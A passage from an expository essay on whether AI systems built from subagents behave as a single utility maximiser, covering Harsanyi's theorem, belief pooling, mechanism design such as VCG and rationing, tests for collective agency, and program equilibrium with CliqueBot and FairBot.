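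- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a lottery between X and Z beats Y when the chance of X is high enough, and loses to Y when it is low enough.

Harsanyi assumes that the group and all its members meet these conditions, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. If the group also prefers an option whenever at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive.

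The group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, because the group is indifferent whenever they all are. If a fair coin decides between two options, each member's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for the two options, and so is the group's. At any other odds, the group's expected utility and each member's still lie the same fraction of the way between their values for the two options. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

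Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish premise 4 by itself, because it assumes that the group is coherent. A geometrical argument needs only the assumption that the group wastes nothing. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses it for two parties who are jointly building a machine to act for them. Applied to the pizza committee, it begins with the four policies that involve no dice:

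| Policy | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Accept neither swap | 4 | 2.4 |
| Accept only mushroom for anchovy | 10 | 0 |
| Accept both swaps | 8.4 | 4 |
| Accept only anchovy for pepperoni | 2.4 | 6.4 |

1. Plot each policy as a point, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bill's on the vertical axis.
2. Let the committee choose between policies at random before the pizza arrives. It can then reach every point on the line between any two policies, so the reachable points form a solid shape with no dents. Mathematicians call such a shape convex.
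3. The Pareto frontier is the upper-right edge of this shape. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side.
4. The slope of the line gives a rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Bill's. With weights that match this rate, no reachable point has a higher weighted sum.

The contract with the die lies on the edge between "accept both swaps" and "accept only anchovy for pepperoni". Along that edge, Ann gains 6 units for every 2.4 that Bill loses. If each of Ann's units counts for 2 and each of Bill's for 5, these changes cancel out, since 6 × 2 and 2.4 × 5 both equal 12. Every policy on the edge then scores 36.8, while accepting neither swap scores 20. With these weights, the committee that rolls a die is maximising a utility function in which pepperoni is worth 2 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 62, and anchovy and mushroom are worth 20 each.

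The argument shows that an expected-utility maximiser could follow any efficient policy, but not that it would have to follow that one. With weights of 2 and 5, a maximiser is indifferent between all the policies on the edge, though Ann and Bill are not. The contract to accept both swaps lies at a corner, so a maximiser would choose it over every other policy at any ratio of weights between 2 to 5 and 5 to 2.

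### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses a flat frontier to criticise the weighted sum. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values the tenth slice as much as the first. Suppose they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The agent gives all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If their weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe could persuade it to take every slice from one and give it to the other.

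Defenders of the weighted sum reply that the parties need only flip a coin when the frontier is flat. Alice and Bob, for example, could build an agent that serves whoever wins the toss. Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers could merge in the same way. When the frontier is curved, as it would be if each extra slice mattered less than the one before, the weighted sum selects a division without a coin flip.

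Alice and Bob may have a reason to like the all-or-nothing result. Suppose they have 20 coins between them. Half the time a slice for Alice costs 1 coin and a slice for Bob costs 2, and the other half the prices are reversed. If they split the money equally, each gets either 10 slices or 5, which averages 7.5. If they spend it all on whoever's slices are cheaper, each gets either 20 slices or none, which averages 10.

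Ngo replies that the loser will want to renege, because once the coin has landed or the prices are known, the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement. Each side also has a motive to lie about its costs during bargaining. The geometric argument still holds, but these objections show that it depends on premise 3, that the parts can keep their agreements. The all-or-nothing deal is especially fragile because it leaves one party with nothing to lose by breaking it.

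Ngo also raises an objection that better enforcement would not resolve. Alice and Bob might want their joint agent to keep treating them fairly in situations neither of them foresaw. A weighted sum of their utilities sets how much each person counts, but it has no term for fairness between them, so it does not require that each gets a share.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence condition. Alice and Bob's joint agent violates independence if it strictly prefers a coin toss for the cake to giving either of them the whole cake, a preference no expected-utility maximiser would have. Garrabrant argues that rational agents should be able to hold such a preference, because they can commit to fairness through an earlier agreement, or even through one they would have made if they could. What the agent owes Bob after the toss then depends partly on the chance he had of getting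 the cake beforehand.

An agent can be fair in this way by maximising the product of the two people's expected utilities instead of their sum. With ten slices, giving everything to Alice scores 10 × 0 = 0, but a fair coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25. The agent still wastes nothing, because raising one person's expected utility without lowering the other's would raise the product, which is already as high as it can be. But it isn't an expected-utility maximiser, so it is an exception to premise 4. The exception may be hard to notice from outside, because after the toss, an agent that sticks to the result behaves exactly like one that had cared only about the winner all along.

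### When the parts disagree about the facts

So far the parts have agreed about probabilities. Dai's locked-safe example showed that two AIs may refuse to merge if they disagree about them. The same problem can arise however the merged agent averages their beliefs. Suppose two agents are considering a duel in which the winner gains 1 unit of utility and the loser loses 2, while both get 0 if they don't fight. Each is 85% sure of winning, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 and wants to fight. But only one can win, so their utilities will sum to 1 − 2 = −1. A merged agent that gave them equal weight would therefore refuse the duel, whatever it believed about who would win.

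Unequal weights do not solve the problem. Suppose the merged agent counts one duellist's utility three times as much as the other's, and the less favoured duellist has three times as much at stake, standing to gain 3 or lose 6. After weighting, the winner gains 3 and the loser loses 6, whoever wins. The total is −3, yet both duellists still want to fight. One can construct such a duel for any pair of positive weights, so the merged agent can avoid the problem only by giving one duellist no weight.

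Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group can't combine its members' beliefs and utilities separately, respect every unanimous preference, and avoid making one member a dictator. In 1995 Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately. Roughly, if members differ enough in both, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity has to copy one member.

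Premise 4 concerns what the parts would agree to, and neither duellist has a reason to sign, because each expects to lose 0.55 by handing the decision to an agent that will refuse to fight. This is true even though there is a case for the merged agent's refusal. The duellists' chances of winning can't add up to 170%, so at least one of them is overconfident, and Mongin later described agreement like theirs to fight as spurious.

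### How far sharing evidence helps

Sharing information might stop the disagreement from arising. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior beliefs can't "agree to disagree". If each person's probability for an event is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different things. If two duellists have the same prior beliefs, each one's eagerness to fight is evidence for the other, and they can't both remain 85% sure once they have fully taken it into account.

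John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach this agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn. For example, suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and it is 1. Part 1 learns only that the number is from 1 to 3 (the other possible messages were 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). Part 2 learns only that it is from 1 to 4 (the others were 5 to 8 and 9 alone). They want to estimate the probability that the number is 3 or 4.

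1. Part 1 announces a probability of 1/3. It would have said 0 if the number were between 7 and 9, so part 2 can rule those numbers out.
2. Part 2 announces 1/2. It would have said 0 if the number were 5 or 6, so part 1 can rule those out.
3. Part 1 announces 1/3 again. If the number were 4, part 1 would now be certain of it, so part 2 can rule out 4.
4. Part 2 announces 1/3, and the two agree.

Parts can agree and still know less than they would if they pooled their evidence. In the two-bit game, suppose each part announces its probability that the bits match. Each says 1/2, because it has seen only its own bit. They agree at once and learn nothing, although either would know the answer if it saw both bits. Parts that want to use everything they know have to share their observations as well as their conclusions.

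All this depends on a common prior. Suppose each duellist starts out 85% sure of winning, for no reason that either could explain to the other. They then watch duellist 1 win a practice bout, a result both consider twice as likely if duellist 1 is going to win the real duel. Duellist 1's confidence rises to 92%, while duellist 2's falls to 74%. Both still want to fight, as anyone more than two-thirds sure of winning does. A second win for duellist 1 would reduce duellist 2's confidence to 59%, and duellist 2 would no longer want to fight. Enough shared evidence can therefore overcome a difference in priors.

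Copies of one AI model that begin with the same beliefs satisfy Aumann's assumption, so sharing what they have seen should bring them to the same view. Subagents built on different models may not satisfy it.

### Letting influence follow accurate predictions

Critch asks what two parties should do if they still disagree after all this discussion. They have different priors and utilities, each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change its mind. They are building a machine to act for both of them, and they want its policy to be Pareto optimal when each judges it by its own beliefs and utilities.

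Critch proves that any such policy has two features. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine observes, so the party whose beliefs better predict the observations gains influence.

In the proof, an imaginary hidden coin, biased according to the starting weights, decides which party is right about the world. The world then works as that party believes, and only that party's utility counts. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary world is the weighted sum of the expected utilities the two parties assign to it, so the policy that maximizes it is on the real Pareto frontier. Since the machine can't see the coin, it treats each observation as evidence about how the coin landed, and this makes the weights shift.

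Suppose Alice and Bob have ten slices of cake to divide after a race, and each is 85% sure that their own horse will win. They give the machine equal starting weights. If Alice's horse wins, the weights become 85 to 15 in her favour and she gets all the cake. If Bob's horse wins, he gets it all. Each expects 8.5 slices, compared with 5 from an even split. The machine would also let the duel go ahead, since it evaluates each side's prospects using that side's own beliefs, and both sides expect 0.55.

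The impossibility result does not apply to the machine because it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate instead of applying one combined view to both utilities. It is a single maximiser in the imaginary world with the coin, but in the real world it seems to change its aims as evidence comes in, and no fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities describes it. If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes and Harsanyi's fixed sum does describe the machine. Parts that share a prior and pool their evidence can therefore settle on one lasting utility function. If their priors differ, an efficient deal between them is a bet on who is right, and like the coin toss over the cake, it gives the loser a reason to renege.

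### Merging parts whose beliefs are also their goals

Critch keeps each party's beliefs attached to its own utilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, go further and treat beliefs and utilities as the same thing. They model a part as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The higher an outcome's probability, the more the part both expects and favours it. The part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. They use the logarithm because training a language model amounts to maximising the log-probability of its training text.

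Two ways of merging parts with different aims are linear pooling and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the parts' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each part's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling is the same as taking Harsanyi's weighted sum of the utilities and turning it back into probabilities. It also matches the last layer of most neural networks, which adds up scores for each outcome before converting them into probabilities.

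A part benefits from a merger if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some parts without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can't either if there are only two outcomes and two parts with different beliefs, because the pooled probability lies between theirs. For instance, if one part gives an outcome a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%, the pooled probability is lower than the first part would like.

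With three or more outcomes, however, a logarithmic merger can benefit every part. Suppose two parts share a favourite outcome but have different second choices:

| | Shared favourite | Part 1's second choice | Part 2's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Part 2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Each part's expected utility is about −0.375 under its own probabilities. It falls to −0.417 under the linear pool but rises to −0.360 under the logarithmic pool. The linear pool averages the parts' probabilities, which makes each part's least favoured outcome more likely without any compensating benefit. The logarithmic pool multiplies them, so any outcome that either part considers unlikely gets less weight and probability shifts towards the favourite they share.

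The result depends heavily on treating expectations as goals. A weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 90% may be hoping for sunshine, and the model can't represent such a part. Even within the model, parts that share all their information may not want to merge. Lee and colleagues construct groups in which no choice of positive weights makes every part better off.

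## Hidden preferences and the incentive to misreport them

Ann and Bill could work out their pizza contract only because each knew the other's utilities. If each knew only their own utilities, they would have to ask each other, and both would have a reason to lie.

Suppose they agree to order whichever pizza has the highest total utility. With honest reports, pepperoni scores 6 + 10 = 16, anchovy 10 and mushroom 4, so they order pepperoni. But if Ann triples all her numbers, anchovy scores 30 and pepperoni only 18 + 10 = 28, so she gets her favourite. Bill can't tell from the numbers that she exaggerated, because the utilities of two people have no common unit.

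Requiring everyone to use a scale from 0 to 10 would not solve the problem. Ann could claim that pepperoni is worth 0 to her, which would leave anchovy and pepperoni tied at 10. A coin toss between them would give her 8 on average, compared with 6 if she is honest.

### Ngo's argument for procedures that reward honesty

Ngo uses this problem to argue that a coalition of expected-utility maximisers would usually not become one itself. The argument runs as follows.

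1. By Harsanyi's theorem, a coherent coalition has to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so whoever builds it needs to know those utilities.
2. In general, the only way to find out what another agent wants is to ask.
3. Agents can lie, and a weighted sum often rewards them for it.
4. Agents that can't guarantee one another's honesty will therefore prefer an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning a way of deciding together in which each does best by reporting honestly.
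5. Such a procedure turns the members' beliefs and goals into a decision, but it need not have beliefs or goals of its own. The coalition as a whole may therefore have no utility function.

Ngo calls this kind of system a coalitional agent. The most familiar procedure on Ngo's list is "I cut, you choose", in which one person divides a cake and the other picks a piece. The cutter can be sure of getting half only by making two pieces that the cutter likes equally, so neither person has to trust the other's description of their tastes.

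The procedure can be wasteful, though. Suppose one side of the cake is chocolate and the other is vanilla. Alice likes only chocolate and Bob only vanilla, but neither knows the other's taste. To be safe, Alice cuts across both flavours. Each gets half of the flavour they like, although a cut between the flavours would have given each of them all of it.

Ngo's other simple procedures include giving each part sole control over one type of decision, picking a part at random to decide, and voting between two options. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Nisan proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, explains why the simple options are so limited. It concerns voting rules that don't use chance or payments. When voters may rank three or more options in any order and any option can win, the only such rule that never rewards a false ranking is to let one fixed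 voter decide.

Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little. The thesis chapter *Mechanism Design* describes a later result by Allan Gibbard about such rules. For honest voting to be the best strategy, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets a single voter determine the result or allows only two options to win.

Even so, Ngo thinks parts have a good reason to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. They can't foresee every situation they will face, so they can't agree in advance on what to do in each. A procedure still works in situations nobody thought of.

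Ngo also sketches a more elaborate design. The parts form the whole's beliefs by trading in a prediction market, where those that predict well make money. They bid for the right to carry out plans, and the winner receives whatever reward its plan earns, so no part has a reason to bid more than it expects to get back. Finally, they vote on which values to use in judging plans. Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers bargaining under ideal conditions would often settle on something like this. If so, one could treat the market prices as the whole's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative, and notes that the voting stage is flawed because parts that can bargain over their votes gain by starting from extreme positions.

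Step 4 of the argument applies only to parts that can't guarantee one another's honesty. If they could, for example by inspecting one another's programs, they wouldn't need a procedure that rewards honesty and could go back to maximising a weighted sum. Ngo's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a composite agent to lack a utility function once its parts become transparent to one another. Ngo's other objections, about reneging and fairness, would still apply.

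### What hidden values cost a buyer and a seller

Cutting across both flavours halved what Alice and Bob got, but a better procedure might have given them more. Economists can calculate the smallest possible loss in some simple cases.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap. Under these conditions, Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

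- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each trader does best by being honest, as long as the other is honest.
- Neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem also covers haggling, where nobody expects honesty. Suppose two traders have settled on their best bargaining strategies. A mediator could ask each of them in confidence for their true value, work out what their strategies would have led them to do, and impose the result. Neither could gain by lying to the mediator, since lying would amount to switching strategies and each was already using their best one. So a procedure in which traders report their values honestly can achieve anything that haggling can. Economists call this the revelation principle.

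To see how large the loss is, suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the traders knew both values, they would trade whenever v is greater than c. This happens half the time, and the average gap between the values is then 1/3, so the average gain is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The best honest procedure yields a smaller average gain.

1. A buyer can always pretend to have a slightly lower value. This buyer would then have the same chance of getting the object, for the same expected payment, as someone who really had the lower value, but would enjoy the object slightly more. To make honesty worthwhile, a procedure must let the buyer's expected gain rise with v, at a rate equal to the chance of getting the object.
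2. A trade at one value therefore raises the expected gain of every buyer with a higher value, and a fraction 1 − v of buyers have one. On average, the buyer must keep at least 1 − v from each trade. By the same reasoning, the seller must keep at least c.
3. Between them, the traders must keep an average of at least 1 − v + c, which is 1 minus the gap. But a trade produces a gain equal only to the gap. Without outside money, the average gap among the trades that take place must therefore be at least 1/2.
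4. If the traders made every worthwhile trade, the average gap would be only 1/3. They would need to keep 2/3 per trade and would produce 1/3. Since they would trade half the time, someone else would have to contribute 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 on average, which is as much as the trades are worth.
5. The cheapest way to raise the average gap is to give up the trades with the smallest gaps. If the traders require a gap of at least m, the average gap among their trades is m + (1 − m)/3. This equals 1/2 when m = 1/4.
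6. The gap is at least 1/4 with probability (3/4)²/2 = 9/32. The average gain is therefore 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, which is about 84% of the possible 1/6.

The traders miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but lose only 16% of the value because they miss the least valuable ones. An ordinary bargaining game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson can do as well. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 1/4, and a buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 1/12.

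For example, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they trade. A buyer with a value of 0.45 offers only about 0.38, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.4. Each side misstates its value in the hope of a better price, and this prevents trade when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 1/4.

This supports premise 1, that hidden information keeps parts from acting as one. A single owner who knew both traders' values would never leave the object with the one who wanted it less. But the loss is fairly modest in this example, and it depends on conditions that the parts of a composite agent may not meet.

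### Parts that cannot walk away

The most important condition here is that neither trader expects to lose by taking part. Two separate AIs considering Dai's merger can refuse it, but a designer may give the subagents in a single system no option to refuse.

Myerson and Satterthwaite point to an earlier procedure by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that makes every worthwhile trade and needs no outside money. However, some traders who already know their own values expect to lose by it. Suppose the buyer and seller in the uniform example use this procedure, with payments set so that both do equally well on average. A buyer who places no value on the object expects to lose 1/12, and any buyer with a value below about 0.41 expects to lose something. These buyers would refuse to take part if they could.

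However, a buyer and a seller who have to sign up before learning their own values each expect to gain 1/12, which adds up to the full 1/6. Subagents that must take part, or that agree to the rules before they know what their tasks will be, could therefore avoid the loss entirely while keeping their values hidden from one another.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also depends on the assumption that traders care only about their average gain and value each extra dollar equally, however much they have. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the traders dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

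Giving the traders less information about their own values can also reduce the loss. In *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, Schottmüller (2023) supposes that the buyer learns only whether v is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether c is below 2/3. They trade at a price of 1/2 if v is above 1/3 and c is below 2/3. This happens 4/9 of the time, with an average gain of 1/3, so the overall gain is 4/27, or 89% of the maximum. Schottmüller raises this to 97.5% by letting each trader learn which of four ranges their value falls in.

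Some of these trades are mistakes. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.4 may buy from a seller with a value of 0.6. But traders who know less about their own values have fewer ways to profit from lying, so a procedure can keep them honest while giving up fewer trades. This complicates the argument from shared information, because here a pair of parts comes closer to acting as one agent when each has less information.

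Schottmüller assumes that each trader's information is independent of the other's. If the information were correlated, a procedure could use one trader's report to check the other's, and the loss could disappear. Telling both traders both values, the remedy recommended in the argument from shared information, would also remove the loss.

### Charging parts for their influence

Parts can also stay honest if they have to pay for the effect they have on the others. The economist William Vickrey designed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nisan explains that bidders do best by bidding what they think the object is worth. Bidding more can't lower the price, and it changes the winner only when the object costs more than the bidder thinks it is worth. Bidding less can only make bidders miss a chance to buy the object for less than they think it is worth.

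The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends this idea to other group decisions. Everyone reports how much each option is worth to them, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each member then pays an amount equal to the harm their presence does to the others.

Suppose a company is choosing between fast and slow delivery. Fast delivery is worth 9 to the sales department. Slow delivery is worth 6 to the factory and 2 to the accounts department. Fast delivery wins by 9 to 8. Without the sales department, the company would have chosen slow delivery, which is worth 8 to the other two departments, so the sales department pays 8 and has a net gain of 1. The other two pay nothing, because leaving either of them out would not change the decision.

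If the factory exaggerates and reports 8 instead of 6, slow delivery wins by 10 to 9. This costs the sales department 9 and gains the accounts department 2, so the factory must pay the difference of 7 for something worth only 6 to it, which leaves it worse off than if it had reported honestly.

The rule works because each part's payoff, after the payment, equals the total value to the group minus an amount that the part's own report can't affect. Each part therefore does best when the group chooses the option with the highest true total, and honest reporting leads the group to choose it.

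If the members of a group report their preferences honestly under VCG, the group maximises the sum of their utilities, although no member knows what the others want. This is consistent with step 5 of Ngo's argument, where he claims only that an incentive-compatible procedure *need not* have a utility function. But it shows that hidden preferences don't necessarily prevent coherence, even when maximising a weighted sum on its own would give members a reason to lie.

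This unity can cost the group a lot of money. The 8 that the sales department pays has to leave the group, because sharing it among the other departments could give them a reason to misreport. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule can always choose the best option, make honesty best whatever the others report, and have the payments sum to zero. *Mechanism Design* notes that a group can sometimes return part of the money without giving anyone a reason to misreport. For example, in an auction of one object among n bidders, each can receive 1/n of the second-highest bid made by the others, since their own bid doesn't affect that amount.

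VCG also requires a currency that every part values in the same way. Subagents might use a limited budget of computing time as this currency, but a subagent with no use for more of it would have little reason to report its preferences truthfully.

Collusion is another danger. Suppose the factory and the accounts department each claim that slow delivery is worth 10 to them. Slow delivery wins by 20 to 9, and neither department pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough. A single part could do the same if it could pass itself off as two. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) describes the Vickrey auction for several objects as popular among academics but little used in practice.

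### Rationing what parts can claim

Parts that frequently deal with each other can do without payments. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, start from two people voting on a yes-or-no question. Each is equally likely to be strongly in favour, mildly in favour, mildly against or strongly against. If they disagree, the one who cares more should get their way, but asking how much they care is useless because both will claim to care strongly. They can only settle disagreements by tossing a coin, which gives the wrong answer in one out of every eight votes, counting those where they agree.

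Now suppose they have 100 such decisions to make, and each person must claim each of the four positions exactly 25 times. Anyone who claims to feel strongly about a minor matter then has one fewer strong claim left for an important one. Each person therefore does best by being as truthful as these limits allow.

The ration sometimes forces people to lie, for example when someone happens to feel strongly in favour 28 times. But the proportion of forced lies is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions, so making a hundred times as many decisions cuts it to about a tenth. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from hidden preferences becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows. A similar ration works for buyers and sellers who trade many times.

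The result holds for any efficient way of making the decisions, including maximising a weighted sum of utilities. Parts that never see one another's aims can therefore come as close as they like to acting on a single utility function, if they make enough decisions together. This considerably weakens premise 1 for systems that run for a long time.

Whoever sets the ration must still know how often each part tends to have each preference, though not what it wants on a given occasion. The proof also assumes that a part's preferences in one decision are independent of its preferences in the others and of the other parts' preferences. A factory with a year of unusually difficult orders, for example, would run out of strong objections even if it reported honestly. If the decisions come one after another, the parts must also be patient enough to care about the later ones.

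### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

VCG and rationing can in theory make a group act as one, but it would also be useful to measure whether a group does. Jørgensen and colleagues turn their behavioural idea of a collective agent into a precise test using two causal models. The detailed model includes every member of the group and what each one wants. The simpler model replaces the members with a single agent with one utility function. The test also requires a translation that matches each change in the detailed model, such as a change in the members' preferences, with a change in the simpler one.

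The group counts as a collective agent if both models predict the same behaviour after every change that the translation covers. The simpler model must fit the group's past behaviour and also predict how the group would respond to new circumstances.

The actor-critic system passes the test exactly, at least when it makes a single decision between two actions. If someone changes which states of the world bring a reward, the critic revises its predictions, and the actor switches actions in just the cases where a single reward-maximiser would. Neither part seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world on its own, but the pair acts as though it had one because it responds to changes in reward as a single reward-maximiser would. The proof assumes that the critic predicts rewards correctly.

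Parts that share a goal can still fail the test because, like the two-bit team, they can get stuck with choices that neither can improve alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this can happen even when neither part has a reason to hide anything. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. They may settle on 0, whereas a single agent choosing for both would always pick 1. They would pass the test if each assumed, when choosing, that the other would then respond in the best way.

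The researchers also apply the test to a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffer from total world pollution. They differ in how much they care about each. The researchers then reduce the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate how much each country pollutes.

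They next try to predict these results by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learns from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences affect their country's. The researchers test its predictions on 500 new cases against a baseline that always predicts the original level of pollution.

The table compares three voting rules by the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries. Under VCG, citizens report their preferences and each country maximises the total. Under median voting, each country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, each country does what a randomly chosen citizen wants.

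| Voting rule | Error treating each country as one agent | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The VCG result is less surprising than it looks, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function. A country that maximises this sum is therefore exactly the kind of agent the simpler model describes. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning.

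The result for median voting is more informative, because the set-up doesn't guarantee that a country's middle vote will behave like a single agent's choice. Median voting also needs no payments. *Mechanism Design* explains that median voting rewards honesty when each voter has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it, as the citizens in this simulation do. The drawback of median voting is that it ignores how strongly people feel.

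A random dictator rule also rewards honesty, since a citizen who might be picked has no reason to name anything but their favourite. On any one occasion, the country acts like a single agent because it follows the citizen it has picked. But the next pick may want something quite different, so no fixed set of goals predicts what the country will do. A rule can therefore keep a group's members honest without combining their aims in a way that makes the group act as one.

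The citizens in the simulation know their own preferences and don't need to know anyone else's. But they respond to the amount that other countries pollute as if they knew it, because the researchers calculate an equilibrium, in which everyone's choice is the best response to everyone else's. The simulation doesn't model how the citizens would learn these amounts or reach the equilibrium.

The results therefore show that parts can form a collective agent without mutual transparency, given a suitable rule and an equilibrium. They don't show how much opacity a group can tolerate, because the researchers never vary what the citizens know about one another. The researchers also don't test whether VCG keeps citizens honest. They assume truthful reports, which rules out the kind of collusion that let the factory and the accounts department get slow delivery for free.

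## Parts that can read one another's programs

VCG needs somebody to collect payments, and rationing needs somebody to hold each part to its ration of claims. Ann and Bill's contract needed something to stop Bill from taking back his veto once the mushroom pizza had arrived. Mutual transparency can sometimes make such enforcement unnecessary, because a part that can read another's program can see whether the other will keep its side of a deal.

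The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. The table gives each player's payoff, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 3 from the other's, so two players who can't read each other's programs both defect and get 0 each, instead of the 2 they would each get by cooperating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists the usual solutions, such as repeating the game, having an outsider change the payoffs, or making conditional promises binding.

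### Program equilibrium

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's source code before choosing their moves. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither player wants to switch. Nobody has to enforce cooperation, because a player who wants to defect must write the defection into their program, where the other program will read it.

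CliqueBot is very fragile, though. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A better program would look at what its opponent does and ignore how the code is written.

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, each simulation starts another one, and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that avoids this. With a small probability it cooperates without running its opponent, and otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result. If two copies of this program play each other and the probability is 1/10, the chain of simulations reaches a program that cooperates without running another after ten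 programs on average, and every program before it copies that choice. Someone who instead submits a program that always defects gets 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs can also reason about each other without running each other's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. A defector can never exploit FairBot, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

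The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and whether the other will depends on what it can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' source code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so the programs find that proof and cooperate.

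The reasoning behind the theorem, applied to this case, runs as follows.

1. Construct a sentence L that says "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof.
3. Combining L with the fact that L has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
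4. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate.
5. That last sentence is L itself, so the steps so far have proved L.
6. Since L has a proof, step 4 implies that both programs cooperate. The system can carry out all of this reasoning, so it contains the proof that the programs are looking for.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version of FairBot with this limit. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") seems more generous because it cooperates by default. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the six steps gives a proof that two copies of CUPOD defect. If the length limit is high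 enough, two copies of DUPOC therefore get 2 each, while two copies of CUPOD get nothing.
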